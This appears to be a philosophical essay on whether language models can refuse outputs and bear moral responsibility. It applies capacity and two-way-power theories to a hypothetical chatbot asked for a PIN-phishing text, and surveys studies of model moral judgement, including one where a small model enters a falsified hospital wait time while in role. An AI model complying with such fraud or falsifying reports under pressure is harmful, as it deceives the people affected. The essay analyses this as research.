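Tesber could have braked, since its brakes worked and nothing kept it from using them. With a language model, people often have the opposite worry, that it may recognise what is wrong with a request and still be unable to leave it unanswered, because it always produces a next token. If this means that a model can never withhold an output, then on Nelkin's view no model can be blamed, because blame requires that the agent could have refrained. Philosophers who define action as a two-way power would go further and deny that the model acts.

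"Output" can mean several things, and a model that cannot withhold one of them may be able to withhold another. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a text message that appears to come from his grandmother's bank and will get her to reply with her PIN. A model that could recognise moral reasons and act on them would have good reason to withhold the message, but whether it could depends on which kind of output is meant.

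### From the next token to the whole conversation

A language model cannot withhold the next token. The probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary add up to 1, and no token stands for producing nothing. In this respect the network is like acid, which cannot avoid dissolving zinc. But something similar is true of people. If a man asks his sister for a PIN, she can't prevent her neurons from being in some state a tenth of a second later, but it doesn't follow that she has to tell him.

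A model can withhold a reply if the program draws the end-of-text token first, and the user then receives an empty message. The network has still scored a token, and the program has still drawn it. An operator can prevent empty replies by excluding the end-of-text token until the reply reaches a minimum length.

More often, a model refuses in words. "I can't help you get her PIN" is an output, but it withholds what the man asked for. A model can also refuse partway through an output, by starting with "Sure", writing half the message, and then stopping to explain why.

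If the operator has connected the model to a phone network, the model can also send the message by writing a request in the agreed format. It withholds the request whenever it writes anything else. The operator can prevent this too by requiring a request in every reply.

An output can be blocked without the model withholding it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers all users of its Claude models, mentions real-time safeguards that may block certain outputs. It also requires that equipment capable of high-risk physical actions, or a controller independent of the model's output, enforce limits on things such as speed and force. If a safeguard blocks the message to the grandmother, she is safe, but the model has acted just as it would have without the safeguard.

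Finally, a model can end the conversation if it has a tool for doing so. Anthropic gave this option to two models in its consumer chat apps in August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*). It directs the models to use the tool only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks for it, and not to use it if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. Ending a conversation withholds rather little, because although the user can send nothing more in it, they can start a new one at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

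The option to end a conversation is now more widely available. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a rule, in force since 12 November, against abusive behaviour towards its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Anthropic's main response to such abuse is to let Claude end the conversation, both in the company's chat app and in its programming tool, Claude Code. Claude Code once lacked this option, and *Section 5*, a set of notes on a welfare assessment of a Claude model, lists its absence among the concerns that came up consistently in interviews with the model.

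This history illustrates the difference between general and specific ability. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 with simulated users before release, the model tended to end harmful conversations when it had a way to. From its release until August 2025, it had no tool for doing this in the chat app, much as a pianist on a flight has no piano.

A model withholds something in each of these ways by producing some tokens instead of others. It must produce an output only in the sense that it must produce tokens, and it can do that without giving the man the message he wants.

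### A first token with three possible outcomes

These invented figures illustrate what could keep a model from refusing. Given the man's request, the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to complying, 0.08 to refusing and 0.02 to stopping at once. For simplicity, each option is a single token, and the first token determines the rest of the reply. The outcome also depends on how the operator has set up the program that picks the token.

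| How the program picks the token | Complies | Refuses | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Always the likeliest token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, with a format rule that excludes refusal | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sampling, with a format rule that excludes refusal and stopping | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, a hundred identical requests would produce about ninety messages, eight refusals and two empty replies. The refusals give the grandmother little protection, because the man can try again, and the chance of two failures in a row is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes refusal more than twice as likely, although the network and its scores don't change.

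Suppose the operator sells a tool for drafting marketing messages and uses the format rule to make every reply ready to send. Before the program draws a token, the operator's software sets the probability of refusing to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so the probability of complying rises from 0.90 to 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98. The rule doesn't affect the network's scores for that token, because the software applies it after the network has computed them.

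Such a rule is harder to write than it sounds, because the model may put a refusal where the message should go. For example, it could write "Never give anyone your PIN", which is a well-formed text message. Assume that the operator has found a way to exclude this too.

### Ability, opportunity or exercise?

Suppose that under ordinary sampling the program draws the complying token and the man gets his message. The 0.08 probability of refusing is little evidence that the model was able to refuse, because two very different models could have the same three probabilities for the man's request. One might refuse 97 per cent of requests to cheat people out of money, across varied phrasings, but only 8 per cent of the time here because the man sounds so worried about his grandmother. The other might refuse 8 per cent of all requests, including harmless ones.

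The model that refuses lasagne requests is like Fluky John, who thought of the right answer by chance. It sometimes refuses a fraud, but it lacks the ability to refuse frauds. The other model has the general ability if a common structure explains its usual refusals, as Michael Smith's test requires. It also had an opportunity to use that ability, since a worried tone doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, but it did not use it.

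If the program always takes the likeliest token, the model will comply every time it receives this exact request. But it still refuses whenever refusing gets the highest score, and the model that usually refuses to help with fraud gives refusing the highest score on nearly all such requests. So it has the general ability and an opportunity to refuse, and again it fails to use them. Someone who thinks determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise will disagree, since the weights and the text now fix the outcome, but she will say the same about people if determinism is true. Random sampling would not give the model any more control, just as tossing a coin would not give a juror more control over a verdict. The random number comes from outside the network.

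The way the program picks tokens can still affect the general ability. Suppose a network gives every fraudulent request a 0.60 probability of complying and a 0.40 probability of refusing. With ordinary sampling, it refuses two frauds in five, but if the program always picks the most likely token, it never refuses one. The network is the same in both cases, so the answer to whether the ability is there depends on whether we mean the network or the whole deployed system. The man is dealing with the whole system, so it seems better to ask about that.

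The format rule removes the model's opportunity to refuse but leaves its general ability to refuse intact. If the operator deletes the rule, the model can refuse to help with the next fraud without retraining. If the rule blocks refusals but allows stopping, the model still has a 2 per cent chance of giving an empty reply, but that is hardly a fair opportunity. The network has no information about the rule, so it doesn't raise the score for stopping to compensate for the blocked refusals.

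### Would a capacity theorist blame the model?

None of this makes the model responsible unless it has the moral abilities that capacity accounts require. Suppose that it has them and that it usually refuses to help with fraud because fraud harms people.

Rudy-Hiller would then say that without the format rule, the model had capacitarian control over refusing, however the program picked the token, and is directly to blame for writing the message. With the rule, the model lacked a fair opportunity to refuse and has an excuse, like the surgeon on her third shift. But we presume that a normal adult has the relevant abilities, and this presumption doesn't extend to a chatbot, so nobody should blame the model before seeing something like the 97 per cent record.

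Fischer and Ravizza would assess the mechanism that produced the message. Without the format rule, that mechanism is the network and the program that picks its tokens. It regularly detects frauds and would refuse most of them, so it is responsive enough by their standard.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is harder to apply. A model can produce sentences that express the required view of itself, as something whose choices affect the world, but its developers may have trained it to produce them. That training could resemble either growing up among people who hold one to account or waking up with motives that a neurosurgeon installed overnight. Fischer and Ravizza wrote about human beings, so they did not need to say where training would fall between these two cases.

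Fischer and Ravizza also need to know whether the format rule is part of the mechanism, and the answer can depend on a detail that no user could detect. The software could set the probability of refusing to zero before it draws, or it could draw from the original probabilities and draw again whenever it gets a refusal. The man would receive his message equally often either way. When the software redraws, 92 of every 100 first draws stand, and in those cases the rule does nothing, like Black. Fischer and Ravizza could then hold the model responsible for a message from a first draw, but not for one from a redraw. When the software sets the probability to zero, the rule affects the probabilities behind every draw. If we count the rule as part of the mechanism, the mechanism would never refuse a fraud, and the model is not responsible.

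The closest parallel to Frankfurt's case combines the format rule with a program that always picks the most likely token. Complying already had the highest score, so the man would have received the same message without the rule. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore set the rule aside and hold the model responsible. Read literally, Rudy-Hiller's definition excuses the model because it had no opportunity to refuse. That seems too lenient, since the rule is not part of why the model complied.

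For Nelkin, whether the model is to blame depends on whether the rule interfered with its ability to refuse. Unlike Black, the operator's software does intervene. It deletes the probability of refusing on every run, even when the model would not have refused anyway. This gives her some reason to excuse the model, though she might reply that deleting an option the model was not going to take is not interference. In simpler cases, she would clearly blame the model if it could have refused and excuse it if the rule is the reason it did not.

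Because Nelkin treats praise and blame asymmetrically, the same rule has a different effect when the message is good. Suppose a granddaughter asks for a text warning her grandmother about people who pretend to be from her bank. The rule again prevents the model from refusing. If the model writes the warning for good reasons, Nelkin can still give it credit, just as she would credit the firefighter who could not have stood by. The operator's rule would then protect the model from blame for helping the grandson without ruling out praise for helping the granddaughter.

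### Models that nobody taught to refuse

A model has an excuse if its operator blocks refusals, and it is exempt, at least where fraud is concerned, if its developer never trained it to refuse. The man can't tell which kind he is using, because neither ever refuses him. To find out, someone would have to remove the operator's restrictions and send a wide range of fraudulent requests. The blocked model would begin to refuse them. The model trained only on obliging replies would still write every message, and blaming it would be like blaming Josie, the infant, for spilling her food.

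The boundary between models that can refuse and models that cannot is not sharp. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often turn down requests and give their reasons, so a model that nobody trained to refuse may still do so occasionally if the conversation resembles one in which a person would. These refusals may show only that the model could easily acquire the ability, as a child who speaks no French could easily learn it. An exemption from responsibility may also be narrow, since a model can be unable to refuse to help with fraud and still be good at refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

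An operator with access to the weights could also train the model further until it stopped refusing. This would remove its ability to refuse, whereas a format rule only blocks that ability. The model would then be like someone who has lost part of her memory. It would be exempt from responsibility from then on, but whoever retrained it would bear considerable responsibility.

A written instruction never to refuse becomes part of the text from which the network computes its scores, but a refusal may still score highest. Similarly, a shop assistant whose manager tells her never to turn a customer away can still turn away one who wants help with a fraud. The order puts pressure on her, which may lessen the blame if she helps, but she still has the opportunity to refuse.

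If the model cannot refuse, it is more important for someone else to be able to. Anthropic's usage policy requires this for high-risk advice in areas such as law and medicine. A qualified person with the authority to change the advice must review it before anyone relies on it, and remains responsible for whether it is accurate and appropriate.

### Two-way powers

Capacity theorists discuss whether the model has an excuse for writing the message. Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez would first ask whether writing it was an action. Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), and Alvarez, in "Agency and Two-Way Powers" (2013), understand an action as the exercise of a two-way power, so what an agent cannot withhold is not her action. On this view, the network's production of a next token is never an action, because the network cannot withhold it. Writing the message to the grandmother could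 be an action if the model was able to refuse. But if the operator's rule excluded both refusing and stopping, writing it was not an action, just as a sneeze is not, and so does not need an excuse.

Frankfurt's case looks like a counterexample, because Jones surely acts when he steals the purse, even though Black has made the theft unavoidable. A defender of two-way powers can reply that Jones was still able to refrain from acting. If Black had taken over his brain, Jones's hand would have closed on the purse, but the action would have been Black's. This is a good reply if Black would have controlled Jones like a puppet, but it is less convincing if he would only have given Jones a stronger motive, since people who act on strong motives still act. The software that redraws is more like a puppeteer, because it throws away a refusal and draws again without giving the network any new reason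 to comply.

Under ordinary sampling, complying and refusing are both possible until the program draws a token, but a two-way power must also be one that the agent controls. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier suggests that an agent is a system that things can be "up to", and questions whether language models are agents and, if so, of what kind. In the example, the network sets the odds and a random number then settles whether the man gets his message, so it is hard to find anything that is up to the model.

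If the program always picks the most likely token, it doesn't use a random number, but the weights and the text then determine the output before the program runs. This would not satisfy Steward, who believes that agency is incompatible with determinism. Someone who favors two-way powers but doesn't share that belief needs to explain how a model could have refused even though its weights and the text led it to comply.

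### Possibility at the level of the agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers such a sense. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

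List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way. He takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "the intentional stance" for treating something as an agent with beliefs and goals. For Dennett, being usefully and extensively predictable from this stance is all it takes to be an intentional system. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that the agency is real, just as successful explanations that mention gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

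Language models often give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs and may seem to disqualify them from the start. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs about the world might help a network predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that held up when the prompt was reworded.

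List thinks that if a system is an intentional agent, we must also regard it as having alternatives. When economists explain why a shopper bought rice, they assume that she could have bought something else and that she chose by comparing the options in light of her preferences. We often explain AI systems in the same way, asking why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping, or why the chatbot wrote the message instead of refusing.

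The critic will answer that the chatbot could not have refused if its program always takes the likeliest token. List's response, which he also gives for human beings, is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Let *m* be the complete micro-state of the chatbot, including its weights, its settings and the exact text of the request. Let *M* be its state as we would describe it if we were treating it as an agent, for example "a helpful model, which tries to avoid assisting fraud, has received a request for a message to obtain someone's PIN". Many different micro-states fit this description. Then:

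- Refusing is possible at the micro-level only if *m* itself can lead to it.
- Refusing is possible at the level of the agent if at least one micro-state that fits *M* leads to it.

When the request is in the man's own words, the probability of complying is 0.90 and that of refusing is 0.08. Suppose that a slightly different wording with the same meaning would change these to 0.30 and 0.65. The program always takes the most likely token, so the chatbot complies with one version and refuses the other. It can only comply given *m*, but it can do either given *M*, and List thinks this is the kind of possibility free will requires. He adds that an agent can be predictable and still have alternatives. For example, his friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but the choice is still his.

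This makes it easy for a system to count as having alternatives. If we describe a thermostat only as being in a fairly cool room, even it may either switch on the heating or leave it off. To guard against this, List says we should credit a system with choice only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test. So does a chess computer, because a function that maps each position to the next explains it as well as describing it as weighing up moves. A system passes, as a human being does, if it is so complex that we can't in practice explain it without mentioning its goals.

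The safeguard leaves two difficulties. First, better methods for explaining networks could make talk of a model's goals unnecessary. Because List treats explanation as evidence, he could say that we would then have discovered that the model never had free will, but he would have to accept that neuroscience might show the same about us. The second, more serious difficulty is how much to include in *M*. If we add that the man sounded worried about his grandmother, perhaps every micro-state that still fits *M* leads to compliance, so refusing is no longer possible. Fischer and Ravizza had the same trouble describing mechanisms. List can say that the best explanation of the chatbot determines the right description, but explanations of the same reply can be more or less detailed depending on what we want to know.

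List's condition of causal control is easier to apply. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm. When the format rule excludes both refusing and stopping, the man gets his message whether or not the model has anything like an aim of helping him. The model therefore has neither causal control over whether it complies nor an alternative to complying.

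A random refusal is also a poor example of withholding. If everything in the model that resembles a goal favours complying but the program happens to draw a refusal, no goal explains the refusal. Rabinowicz and List (2014), in *Two intuitions about free will*, distinguish what an agent can do from what the agent can do with endorsement, and contrast an endorsed choice with "indeterministic picking". List applies a similar idea to Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. On List's reading, Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values. A model that firmly refuses to help with fraud could be free in the same way, even if a high sampling temperature would occasionally make it comply.

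### Voyager, Spitenik and the limits of free will

Frank Martela argued in "Artificial intelligence and free will" (2025) that some existing systems meet List's conditions. His abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, describes Voyager, a system that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela focuses on language models combined with memory, planning and execution units, which can set themselves goals, break them down into plans, and change tactics in response to feedback. He argues that the only workable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives, and act on their intentions.

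Martela calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List broadly agrees with him but rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

Martela's argument is stronger for Voyager than it would be for the man's chatbot. Suppose Voyager runs out of wood while building a shelter, leaves to find trees, and returns to finish the walls. The goal of building a shelter explains this behavior much better than a list of tokens could. The chatbot produces one reply, and a description of the text it received may explain that reply about as well as attributing goals to it would.

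Longer tasks also give a system more occasions to withhold something. A model with a 2 per cent chance of breaking off at each of fifty steps has a 64 per cent chance of doing so before the end. This would count as choosing to stop only if the chance of stopping rose when there was a reason to stop.

Even if Voyager has free will, it may have no idea that anything matters morally. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral thinking. He finds it plausible that great apes have free will, although non-human animals largely lack this capacity. Tesber might likewise have free will without it, since it chooses between braking and driving on according to its goals. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela also says that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. The article adds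 that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, but that doesn't follow even if the agent is responsible. Someone who hires an assassin is no less responsible for the death because the assassin has free will.

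## Models whose moral judgements shift with irrelevant details: measuring the capacity

The chatbot that refuses 97 per cent of frauds is hypothetical. Researchers have to test real models to find out whether any has the abilities that a capacity account requires. Most do this by asking a model for a moral judgement, changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and asking again.

### Does a machine get the benefit of the doubt?

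Rudy-Hiller lets us presume that the surgeon who forgets the chart was able to remember it. We have good reason to presume this, because adults who can explain why it is wrong to put a patient at risk can nearly always notice a patient at risk and do something about it. People acquire these abilities together as they grow up, so we can infer the ones we haven't seen from the ones we have. We also know what usually causes these abilities to fail, such as brain damage and exhaustion.

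Neither ground applies to a language model. It learned to explain why things are wrong from text in which people explain it, and it could do this well while lacking the rest of the capacity. We also don't know in advance which irrelevant details will change its judgements, and they can include details nobody would think to check for in a person. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

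We presume that other people have the abilities moral responsibility requires, but this shortcut is reasonable only where it usually gives the right answer. It can therefore be fair to demand proof from machines that we never demand from each other. If we presume abilities that a model lacks, we blame something that could not have done better, and we may stop examining the role of the people who built it.

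A pilot's licence is a better guide, because nobody presumes that a normal adult can land an aeroplane. She has to show that she can, under a range of conditions, and the licence covers only certain types of aircraft. A model's record would likewise cover one version, one setup and one range of problems, and a new version would need a new record. Given such a record, we could presume that the model had the ability on a particular occasion unless something suggested otherwise, much as we do with the surgeon.

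*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Capacity accounts of responsibility require competence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe three obstacles that the article identifies. First, a model may be reproducing something from its training data instead of reasoning (the "facsimile problem"). Second, moral judgement depends on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. Third, one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, which makes it hard to say what its own judgement is. To address these obstacles, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, who co-wrote the article, and their colleagues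 call for adversarial tests, which try to break the appearance of competence, alongside confirmatory ones.

Existing tests are often too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most of them for supplying scenarios with the moral features already picked out, scoring the verdict but not the reasoning, and rarely checking whether a model can tell that it needs more information. The surgeon's difficulty was noticing that the chart mattered, and a test question that mentions the unread chart removes that difficulty.

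### Picnics and bad smells

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran one of the more adversarial tests. They collected sixty "moral distractors", thirty short stories and thirty pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from a duty. They placed each story before a moral problem, usually with the word "Later" in between to make the story even less relevant.

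The problems came from three collections. One has 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions, and in about half of them the right action is obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring him. The researchers also used 500 everyday situations, which the model had to call good, acceptable or wrong, and 250 longer quarrels from an internet forum. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B ("B" stands for billions of weights).

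In the scenarios with no obvious answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When the answer was obvious, unpleasant stories made Llama about 30 points less likely to choose the right action. Gemma became 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong.

These figures are changes in probability, so they don't show how many answers changed. After a 30-point drop from 0.95 to 0.65, for example, the right action is still the more likely one. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points in any model, so at least 21 of Llama's 30 points came from adding an unrelated story, not from its unpleasantness. In Gemma's verdicts on other people, by contrast, the unpleasantness mattered a great deal.

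Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama worse. Letting Qwen reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, its reasoning considered whether the bad experience had put the person in a bad mood, and so what they were likely to do. That is a sensible way to predict behaviour, but the test was meant to measure moral judgement. A model that answers by predicting what people do after a bad day may still be able to judge what they ought to do, and the test would record a failure of moral judgement anyway.

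The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study. Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to more powerful models.

### One quarrel, several tellings

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is a larger study that counts changed answers directly. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from early 2025, recent enough that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Four models judged each post and eleven altered versions of it, choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, nobody was, or more information was needed.

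Some alterations were trivial, such as adding that the weather was warm. Others retold the quarrel in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. A third group added a sentence meant to sway the judge, like "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". In a separate test on a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the procedure, for instance by moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where an operator normally puts standing instructions.

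A model can change its verdict by chance, so the researchers also gave each model every original post three times. The first column below shows the share of posts on which the three verdicts were not all the same. The other columns show how often an alteration changed the verdict.

| Model | Identical text | Trivial edits | Point of view | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
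| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21.0% |

Changing the point of view clearly affected the models' judgements, but trivial edits had little effect beyond chance. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on identical text and the least consistent when the instructions were moved, so one kind of consistency is a poor guide to another.

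When the researchers dropped the instructions and showed the models only the story, the models blamed the narrator in 9 per cent of cases instead of 38, and mostly offered support and practical advice. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to detect the narrator's fault, since a friend who hears the same story may see the fault and decide not to mention it.

### What follows for receptivity

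Fischer and Ravizza hold that receptivity to reasons must be regular and form a pattern that other people can understand. If each quarrel has one right verdict, a model that gives different verdicts on two tellings of the same quarrel is wrong at least once. Qwen's verdict changed on 30.2 per cent of retellings. Each quarrel had an original and two retellings, so Qwen made the fewest errors if its changes came in pairs and only the verdict on the original was wrong. In that case, 30.2 per cent of the quarrels have one wrong verdict out of three, and about 10 per cent of all the verdicts are wrong. The minimum for GPT-4.1 is about 6 per cent. These changes don't set a maximum, because a model can give the same wrong verdict twice.

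A change of verdict from "you were at fault" to "you were both at fault" is less serious, because the narrator is still to blame. Across all the altered stories, only 28 per cent of GPT-4.1's changes of verdict reversed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78 per cent of Qwen's. If those shares also hold when the story is retold from a different point of view, the retelling reversed whether the narrator was to blame in about 5 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 and 24 per cent for Qwen.

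How often a model changed its verdict also varied with its original verdict. It changed on 9 per cent of the altered versions when it had originally blamed the other party alone, and on 54 per cent when it had blamed nobody. Many of these quarrels were close calls, which people also disagree about. Some may have no single right verdict, which would lower the minimum error.

On this evidence, GPT-4.1 probably recognises the reasons in a clear quarrel regularly enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, at least while the instructions stay in the same place. Qwen is a doubtful case. The figure of 39 per cent is hard to reconcile with regular receptivity, since nobody would understand a judge whose verdicts depended on which page of the file explained her duties. A defender of GPT-4.1 could say that an operator puts the instructions in one place and leaves them there, so we should test the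 system as deployed. That seems fair, but the results would then apply only to that arrangement.

Even a perfect score for consistency would not establish receptivity. The other party alone was at fault in 56 per cent of the original verdicts, and a program that always gave that verdict would be perfectly consistent without recognising any reasons. We also need to change a morally relevant detail and see whether the verdict changes in the right direction.

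*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compares how readily nine models gave way when nudged towards a better or a worse answer. A score of 1 means that they yielded equally in both directions, and a higher score means that they yielded more to nudges towards the better answer. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral ones. GPT-4o, an older model, gave way to harmful nudges that invoked moral authority 10 per cent of the time at baseline and 56 per cent of the time with unlimited room to reason.

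Training a model to be consistent may not stop irrelevant details from shifting its moral judgements. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained by rewarding its own moral arguments became more decisive, but its tendency to side with whichever party was telling the story fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. A developer could train a model to pass a test of stability without making it any better at recognising reasons.

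### Saying no, and doing nothing

The best-known evidence of bias in models' moral judgement comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The dilemmas included whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to allow an assisted suicide. Omission bias, the tendency to favour doing nothing, was stronger in the models than in people, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

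The models also tended to answer "no". If a model answers "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?", it has given opposite advice about the same choice. A second study with 474 new participants reworded the dilemmas to test this, and a third used quarrels from Reddit. People showed no such tendency in either study. In an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues, GPT-4o was an exception to the bias towards "no".

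The fourth study looked for the source of the two biases. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text showed neither bias, and neither did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained as a chatbot showed both. So the training that makes a model polite and careful can also make it lean towards "no" for reasons unrelated to the question.

The 2025 finding of a bias towards "no" no longer describes the larger models when they reason first, though it may still describe them when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits the bias into components and measures them in newer models, with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 still scored −0.32 on one component, where zero means no bias. At the maximum setting, it scored −0.02, +0.02 and +0.02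 on the three components reported here. GPT-5.5 at its high setting also scored within 0.03 of zero on each. GPT-5.4 mini, however, scored 0.32 on one component even after some reasoning.

Reasoning does not always make a model's verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four earlier reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and these still changed 19 per cent of their verdicts when the procedure changed.

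Other recent work suggests that the tests have underrated models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which experts list the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' essays had scored poorly against these lists. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts included, whereas the same models' essays covered 68 to 72 per cent.

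This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter. But four much smaller models did almost as well, covering 81 to 86 per cent, and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. It seems likelier that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning than that small, old models are very good at moral reasoning as a whole. Zhu and Lazar treat organising the considerations into a sound answer as a separate, more advanced ability.

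### The hospital's waiting times

All of these tests measure what a model says about a moral problem. Reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one recognises, is a separate capacity, as it was for psychopaths who could say which acts were wrong. A language model's judgements and actions both consist of tokens, so they are easy to confuse, but a model that condemns fraud when asked for its opinion may still write the fraudulent message to the grandmother.

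In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 versions of a dilemma about a crashing car. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing whom to save, and more to good consequences when they chose first and explained afterwards. At least some of the reasons they gave afterwards are therefore unlikely to be what produced the choice.

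Measuring reactivity requires comparing a model's judgement with its conduct. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital where emergency patients waited an average of 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the director has said that the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter the true figure, enter 29, or ask for more time. The model is given the story in two separate conversations. In one, it reads about Dana and is asked which option is right. In the other, it is put in Dana's position and has to reply with only the letter of an option.

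OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it was put in Dana's role, it entered 29 minutes instead in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios where its conduct showed some sign of pressure, it usually did what it had judged wrong.

Temptation explains only part of this. Each scenario had a twin without the incentive. In Dana's twin, for example, nobody's job depended on the figure. OLMo-3 still went against its own judgement in one in ten of the twins. One reason is that it could reason before judging but had to act at once. To remove this difference, Reblitz-Richardson had five models answer with a single letter both when judging and when acting, on a wider set of 586 scenarios. The incentive then widened the gap between judging and acting by about 2 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 3 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It had no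 detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Meta's model started from the same weights and differ only in their later training, so language models don't necessarily have this gap.

An earlier experiment by Strakhov, with Claude as co-author, found much more disagreement. Nine models gave their view of a dilemma and then faced it as agents that could act by calling tools, and 48 per cent of their choices changed. But each model chose only once in each role, so we don't know how many choices would have changed if the models had been asked again in the same role. Reblitz-Richardson's smaller figures are more trustworthy because they come with a comparison, but they measure only which letters models pick from a menu, which is quite different from sending a false figure to a real state board.

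As Dana, OLMo-3 entered the false figure 20 times out of 32 and did something else the other 12 times, with the incentive in place. This easily satisfies Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity, which requires doing otherwise only once. Sekatskaya (2026) holds in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models are weakly responsive to reasons, and by that low standard she may well be right. Brink and Nelkin would require Dana to act regularly on the reason not to enter the false figure, and 12 times out of 32 is too few to meet that requirement.

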